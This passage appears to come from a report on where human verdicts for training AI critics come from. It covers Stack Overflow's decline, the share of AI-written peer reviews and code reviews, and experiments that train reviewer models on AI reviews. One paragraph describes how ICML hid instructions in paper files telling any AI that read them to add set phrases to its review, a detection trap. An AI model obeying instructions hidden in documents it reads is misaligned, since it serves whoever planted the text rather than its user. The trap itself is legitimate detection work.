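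The checklist score is a biased measure of quality, since the third critic trained on the same checklist. It also favours completeness. The teachers' comments scored only 0.69 before the rewriting, partly because they covered fewer aspects of the essay. SEFORA's test instead penalises a critic for raising more points than the instructor did. A teacher who mentions only the most important problem may help the student more than one who lists them all, but would get a lower checklist score.

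Other projects use a language model to generate the reasons for the marks. In *A Unified Framework to Elicit Structured Feedback for Interpretable Multi-Trait Essay Scoring* (2026), the model receives a Chinese essay with marks from human experts and writes comments on content, structure and expression. The reasons in these comments are inferred, so they may not match what the experts had in mind.

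Teachers' corrections of machine-written feedback could supply more human judgement. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026) examines 1,349 AI drafts of feedback on short answers and the messages that 117 teachers sent. Each edited message could form a preference pair with its draft, as a corrected translation does with the uncorrected one. A draft that a teacher sent unchanged is weaker evidence, because the teacher may have approved of it or just been short of time.

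## Is the supply of human verdicts shrinking or filling with AI text?

When a teacher edits AI-written feedback, the result mixes human and machine verdicts. Peer reviews and code reviews now contain the same mixture. Meanwhile, the largest programming forum has almost stopped receiving new questions. Older records are still available, but a developer who wants recent human verdicts has fewer places to find them and can't always tell whether a person wrote them.

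### The decline of Stack Overflow

Programmers posted 207,204 questions on Stack Overflow in March 2014, its busiest month. They posted 3,314 in December 2025 and 1,442 in July 2026, 99.3% fewer than at the peak. These counts come from PPC Land, a marketing news site, which took them from Stack Exchange's public database. Counts made on other dates can differ because the database leaves out questions that users or moderators have since deleted.

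| Period | Questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 (highest year) | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so almost all of the 39% fall between 2016 and 2022 had other causes. One may be the site's reputation for harsh moderation. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which met an obstacle such as being closed, getting no response or receiving a negative score without explanation.

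*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites to separate ChatGPT's effect from the older decline. Two were programming forums in Russian and Chinese, whose users had trouble reaching ChatGPT, and two covered mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. If all five sites would otherwise have followed similar trends, any extra fall in posts on Stack Overflow was due to ChatGPT. This extra fall averaged 15% over the first six months and had reached about 25% by the end of April 2023. The researchers consider 25% a lower bound because ChatGPT probably reduced posting on the comparison sites too.

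This comparison does not extend to 2026, because later models are good at mathematics and people in Russia and China have models of their own. AI is the most likely cause of most of the fall since 2023, but its exact share is unknown. A forum's decline can also cause further decline, because people have less reason to write answers that few will read.

Good posts disappeared in those six months as well as bad ones. Votes per post stayed about the same, and people who had posted before cut back more than newcomers did. The most experienced users reduced their answers more than their questions. A thread with four answers yields up to six preference pairs, while one with three yields at most three, so losing a quarter of the answers can halve the number of pairs available for mining.

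Stack Overflow's archive still has about 24 million questions and 36 million answers, which is plenty for a project the size of *WorldPM*. But few people now vote on answers about new tools, so a critic trained on the archive may prefer methods that programmers have abandoned.

### How many peer reviews does AI write?

The number of peer reviews is growing, but AI is writing more of them. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, classified 15,899 reviews from ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated and more than half of the reviews as involving some AI. Emi's company, Pangram, sells AI-text detectors, so it benefits from concern about the problem. But it also checked its detector on reviews from ICLR 2022, which predate ChatGPT, and the detector labelled none of them fully AI-generated and about 1 in 10,000 heavily AI-edited.

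An outside test also found that Pangram's detector rarely labels human writing as AI, but it suggests that reviews counted as "fully" AI-generated may include some whose main points came from a person. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, took reviews from 2017 or earlier and had language models polish, expand or replace them. Pangram's detector flagged none of the originals, although it may have seen some of them in training. It labelled as AI 3.1% of the polished reviews and 92.6% of those in which a model had expanded a person's main points into a full review.

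Pangram's 21% therefore probably includes reviews in which a person supplied the judgements and AI wrote the sentences. These reviews are still partly human verdicts, but a developer can't easily recover the human part. In Saha and colleagues' test, the expanded reviews were about four times as long as the original notes, and the model could add its own criticisms because it had the paper.

Other detectors allow a comparison over time. Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a detector on reviews from 2021 and applied it to about 500 papers a year. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, ran two existing detectors, MELD and GigaCheck, on nearly 300,000 ICLR reviews. The table shows the percentage of reviews that each detector classed as AI-written.

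| ICLR year | Shen and Wang | Pangram | MELD | GigaCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 2024 | 7.3 | Not reported | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| 2025 | 20.0 | Not reported | 17.8 | 15.9 |
| 2026 | Not reported | 21 | 44.6 | 16.5 |
| 2027 | Not reported | Not reported | 62.7 | 16.8 |

The detectors roughly agree up to 2025 and then diverge. In Gusev's tests, MELD flagged 39.5% of human reviews that AI had only polished, while GigaCheck flagged 7.7%. But GigaCheck missed about a third of the reviews that five language models had written from the paper alone. For 2027, MELD probably overestimates how many reviews were fully AI-written, and GigaCheck probably underestimates it.

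AI use in peer review is also growing outside machine learning. Shen and Wang classified 12.3% of reviews at *Nature Communications* in 2025 as AI-written, up from 1.7% a year earlier. They also cite a survey reported in *Nature*, in which more than half of 1,600 academics said they had used AI tools while reviewing.

### How conferences responded

In November 2025, ICLR reminded reviewers that they had to disclose any use of AI and were responsible for what it wrote. Reviewers who posted very poor reviews, with false claims or invented references, risked having their own papers rejected. ICLR later reported running two detectors on all 76,139 reviews and telling area chairs when both flagged a review as entirely AI-generated. Area chairs then treated this as one possible sign of a poor review. The organisers didn't want to punish reviewers whose judgements were sound. That is reasonable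 for a conference, but it means developers can't assume the public record is free of AI-written reviews.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML 2026 detected reviewers' use of AI. The organisers hid an instruction in each paper's file, telling any AI that read it to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a person would almost never use both by chance. This method caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. ICML deleted these reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by the reviewers responsible.

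The 1% is a minimum, because the trap catches only reviewers who give the file to an AI and copy its output. Gusev cites a survey in which 22.5% of reviewers under the same ban said they had used AI.

### Do reviewers still find different problems?

Gusev also tested whether reviews of the same paper are becoming more alike in substance. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, listed the problems in each review and matched those that were the same. For two reviews that raise sets of problems *A* and *B*, the overlap is

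$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|, |B|)}$$

The average overlap between the problems raised in two reviews of the same paper rose from 12.0% at ICLR 2026 to 21.3% at ICLR 2027. If one review raises five problems, another raises eight and they share one, the overlap is 1/5, or 20%. Reviews didn't get shorter, but a third reviewer added 5.46 new problems on average to those found by the other two, down from 6.12.

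Reviews flagged by MELD account for much of the change. In 2026 and 2027, two flagged reviews of a paper overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Similar wording can't explain most of this gap, because having AI rewrite pairs of older human reviews raised their overlap by less than one point. Overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%, perhaps because some reviewers took ideas from AI and wrote them up themselves.

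Some of the rise may have nothing to do with AI. The 2027 review form asked for "critical" strengths and weaknesses, which could have directed reviewers to the same main points. Gusev's measurements also depend on language models to match the problems, and no human checked the matches.

If the convergence is real, averaging several reviews of a paper becomes less useful, because reviewers who consult the same model will share its mistakes. The scores may also be biased, because Emi found that they were higher in reviews with more AI involvement. Using AI may raise the scores, or reviewers who score generously may be more likely to use it.

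### Who writes code review comments?

In some projects, AI already writes most of the comments. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined GitHub projects that had at least 100 stars (a measure of popularity) and received changes from both AI agents and people.

| Comments | On agents' changes | On people's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 72.5% | 55.9% |
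| Written by people, as commands to AI agents or other tools | 9.5% | 2.8% |
| Written by people, all others | 18.0% | 41.3% |

Even the last row overstates the supply of human criticism, since it includes remarks such as "thanks" and "done". But projects that use agents probably attract more AI reviewing than most. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* (2026) reports that Copilot, the company's own tool, does more than one in five code reviews across the site.

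*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in open-source AI projects, people still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. However, the number of comments per thousand lines of code fell, so the supply of criticism can shrink even when the review rate is steady.

Agent-written code changes also get reviewed more often than before. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share with no review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the rate for human-written changes. But some of the reviewers are AI. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that the number of agent-written pull requests with an AI review grew from about 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to roughly 80,000 in the third.

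AI comments are easier to remove from code reviews than from peer reviews, because the tools usually post from their own accounts. Duma and colleagues still found more than 1,100 automated comments labeled as human. Filtering by account also misses AI text that a person pastes in.

The AI comments may still be useful if people respond to them. As with human comments, a later fix is some evidence that the criticism was worth making. GitHub also records programmers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Copilot's comments.

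### Training an AI reviewer on AI reviews

If AI-written reviews enter the training data, the next critic learns partly from an earlier one. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, tested the effect in four steps:

1. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2023.
2. They had this model review papers from ICLR 2024.
3. They made four copies of the model and trained each on the same number of 2024 reviews. The model's own reviews made up 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of these, and the rest were official ICLR reviews.
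4. Each copy then reviewed 2,000 papers that no model had trained on, three times each.

They measured the variety of the ratings by their entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here *p* is the share of reviews that give rating *k*. Entropy is 0 if every paper gets the same rating and rises as a model spreads its ratings more evenly across the scale. To compare the written reviews, the researchers converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured the distances between the lists.

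| AI-written share of training reviews | Rating entropy | Distance between reviews of the same paper | Spread across papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.31 | 0.159 | 0.609 |
| 33% | 2.14 | 0.153 | 0.584 |
| 66% | Below 2.31 | 0.147 | 0.580 |
| 100% | 2.18 | 0.142 | 0.579 |

An entropy of 2.31 is equivalent to using about 5.0 ratings equally often (2 to the power 2.31), and 2.18 is equivalent to using about 4.5. Reviews of the same paper became about 11% more alike, and reviews of different papers about 5% more alike. Similarity between reviews of the same paper rose steadily with the AI share, but the ratings varied least at a 33% share. Much of the damage can therefore occur while most of the data is still official. The experiment didn't test smaller AI shares, such as the 21% that Pangram reported for ICLR 2026.

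The model also became more lenient towards weak papers. When an official reviewer had given a 3, the model trained only on official reviews also gave a 3 36.0% of the time. The model trained only on AI reviews did so 21.8% of the time and gave most of these papers a 5 or 6. A developer could easily miss this, because the share of all papers on which the model matched at least one official reviewer fell only from 74.6% to 72.5%.

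Part of the narrowing may come from how the model generated its reviews. Ho and colleagues report a sampling temperature of 0.6, which makes likely words even more likely. At that temperature, if the model assigns one rating twice the probability of another, the first appears about 3.2 times as often as the second (2 to the power 1/0.6). If they used this setting for the training reviews too, the next model learned from a narrower distribution of ratings than the first model predicted. People who use AI to write reviews also get text generated at settings they didn't choose, so the effect could occur outside the experiment.

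Ho and colleagues then trained the models for another round. When this round used only AI reviews, models that had trained on 33% AI reviews in the previous round wrote reviews of the same paper that were 7.9% closer together than those of models without the earlier exposure. When it used only official reviews, the two groups' reviews were about equally varied. Further training on official reviews may therefore undo much of the harm, if developers can still find enough of them.

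The experiment used one small model trained on its own unedited output, while real AI-written reviews come from many stronger models and often include a person's ideas. The distances may reflect style as well as substance. Ho and colleagues point out that more varied judgements are not necessarily more accurate. Still, the lenient ratings suggest that the model lost some useful criticism along with the variety.

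### Can steering restore the lost variety?

Ho and colleagues also tried a possible remedy that doesn't require retraining: activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes internally while it writes. For each of 500 papers, they gave the model trained only on AI reviews an official review and one of its own, and recorded the difference in its activations. They averaged these differences and added a quarter of the average to the model's last layer as it wrote new reviews.

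| | Before steering | After steering | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches at least one official rating | 72.5% | 73.4% | 44% |
| Rating entropy | 2.18 | 2.20 | 13% |
| Spread across papers | 0.579 | 0.585 | About 20% |
| Distance between reviews of the same paper | 0.142 | 0.132 | None (it fell further) |

Steering restored nearly half of the lost agreement but little of the variety, and it made reviews of the same paper even more alike. This isn't surprising, since steering pushes every review in the same direction. It could correct a general habit, such as leniency, but it can't supply an unusual objection to a particular paper.

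Ho and colleagues used the same technique in TrustReviewer, a critic trained on 112,743 official reviews from ICLR 2018 to 2025. It matched at least one official rating on 73.9% of the test papers without steering and 75.4% with it, compared with 73.1% for OpenReviewer, which uses the same base model. But its reviews of the same paper were less varied than OpenReviewer's, and steering again reduced the variety slightly. The training data include reviews from 2024 and 2025, when detectors flagged between 6% and 20% of reviews for AI text.

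### Keeping AI text out of training data

The simplest way to keep out AI text is to use only verdicts written before ChatGPT's release. But those verdicts are increasingly dated, and the cutoff would exclude most ICLR reviews because the conference has grown so much.

Developers could also filter newer text with a detector. Saha and colleagues conclude that detectors aren't accurate enough for punishing reviewers, but a developer can accept more mistakes. If a detector wrongly flags 3% of the reviewers who only polished their writing, accusing them would be a serious injustice, but leaving their reviews out of a training set would do little harm. However, people writing in a second language have more reason to polish their reviews with AI, so a strict filter could remove their opinions more often than other people's.

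### Who can use the records?

Stack Overflow's posts have Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse them if they give credit and share adapted versions on the same terms. PPC Land notes that this leaves the company little power to charge for them. Reddit does charge for its data, and its licensing revenue has reached $36 million in a quarter, compared with $549 million from advertising. In June 2025, Reddit sued Anthropic, alleging that it had trained on Reddit's content without permission.

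*WorldPM*'s comparison of forums showed that Stack Exchange's free data is often better for training critics than Reddit's paid data. Reddit's data may be worth paying for in areas that Stack Exchange hardly covers, such as fiction, where *LitBench* trained a useful critic on Reddit votes.

Licences and payments don't give AI developers access to verdicts that people no longer make in public. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that conversations with a chatbot belong to the company that runs it. A programmer who would once have downvoted a faulty answer on Stack Overflow may now tell a chatbot that its code doesn't work, and other AI developers will never see that verdict.
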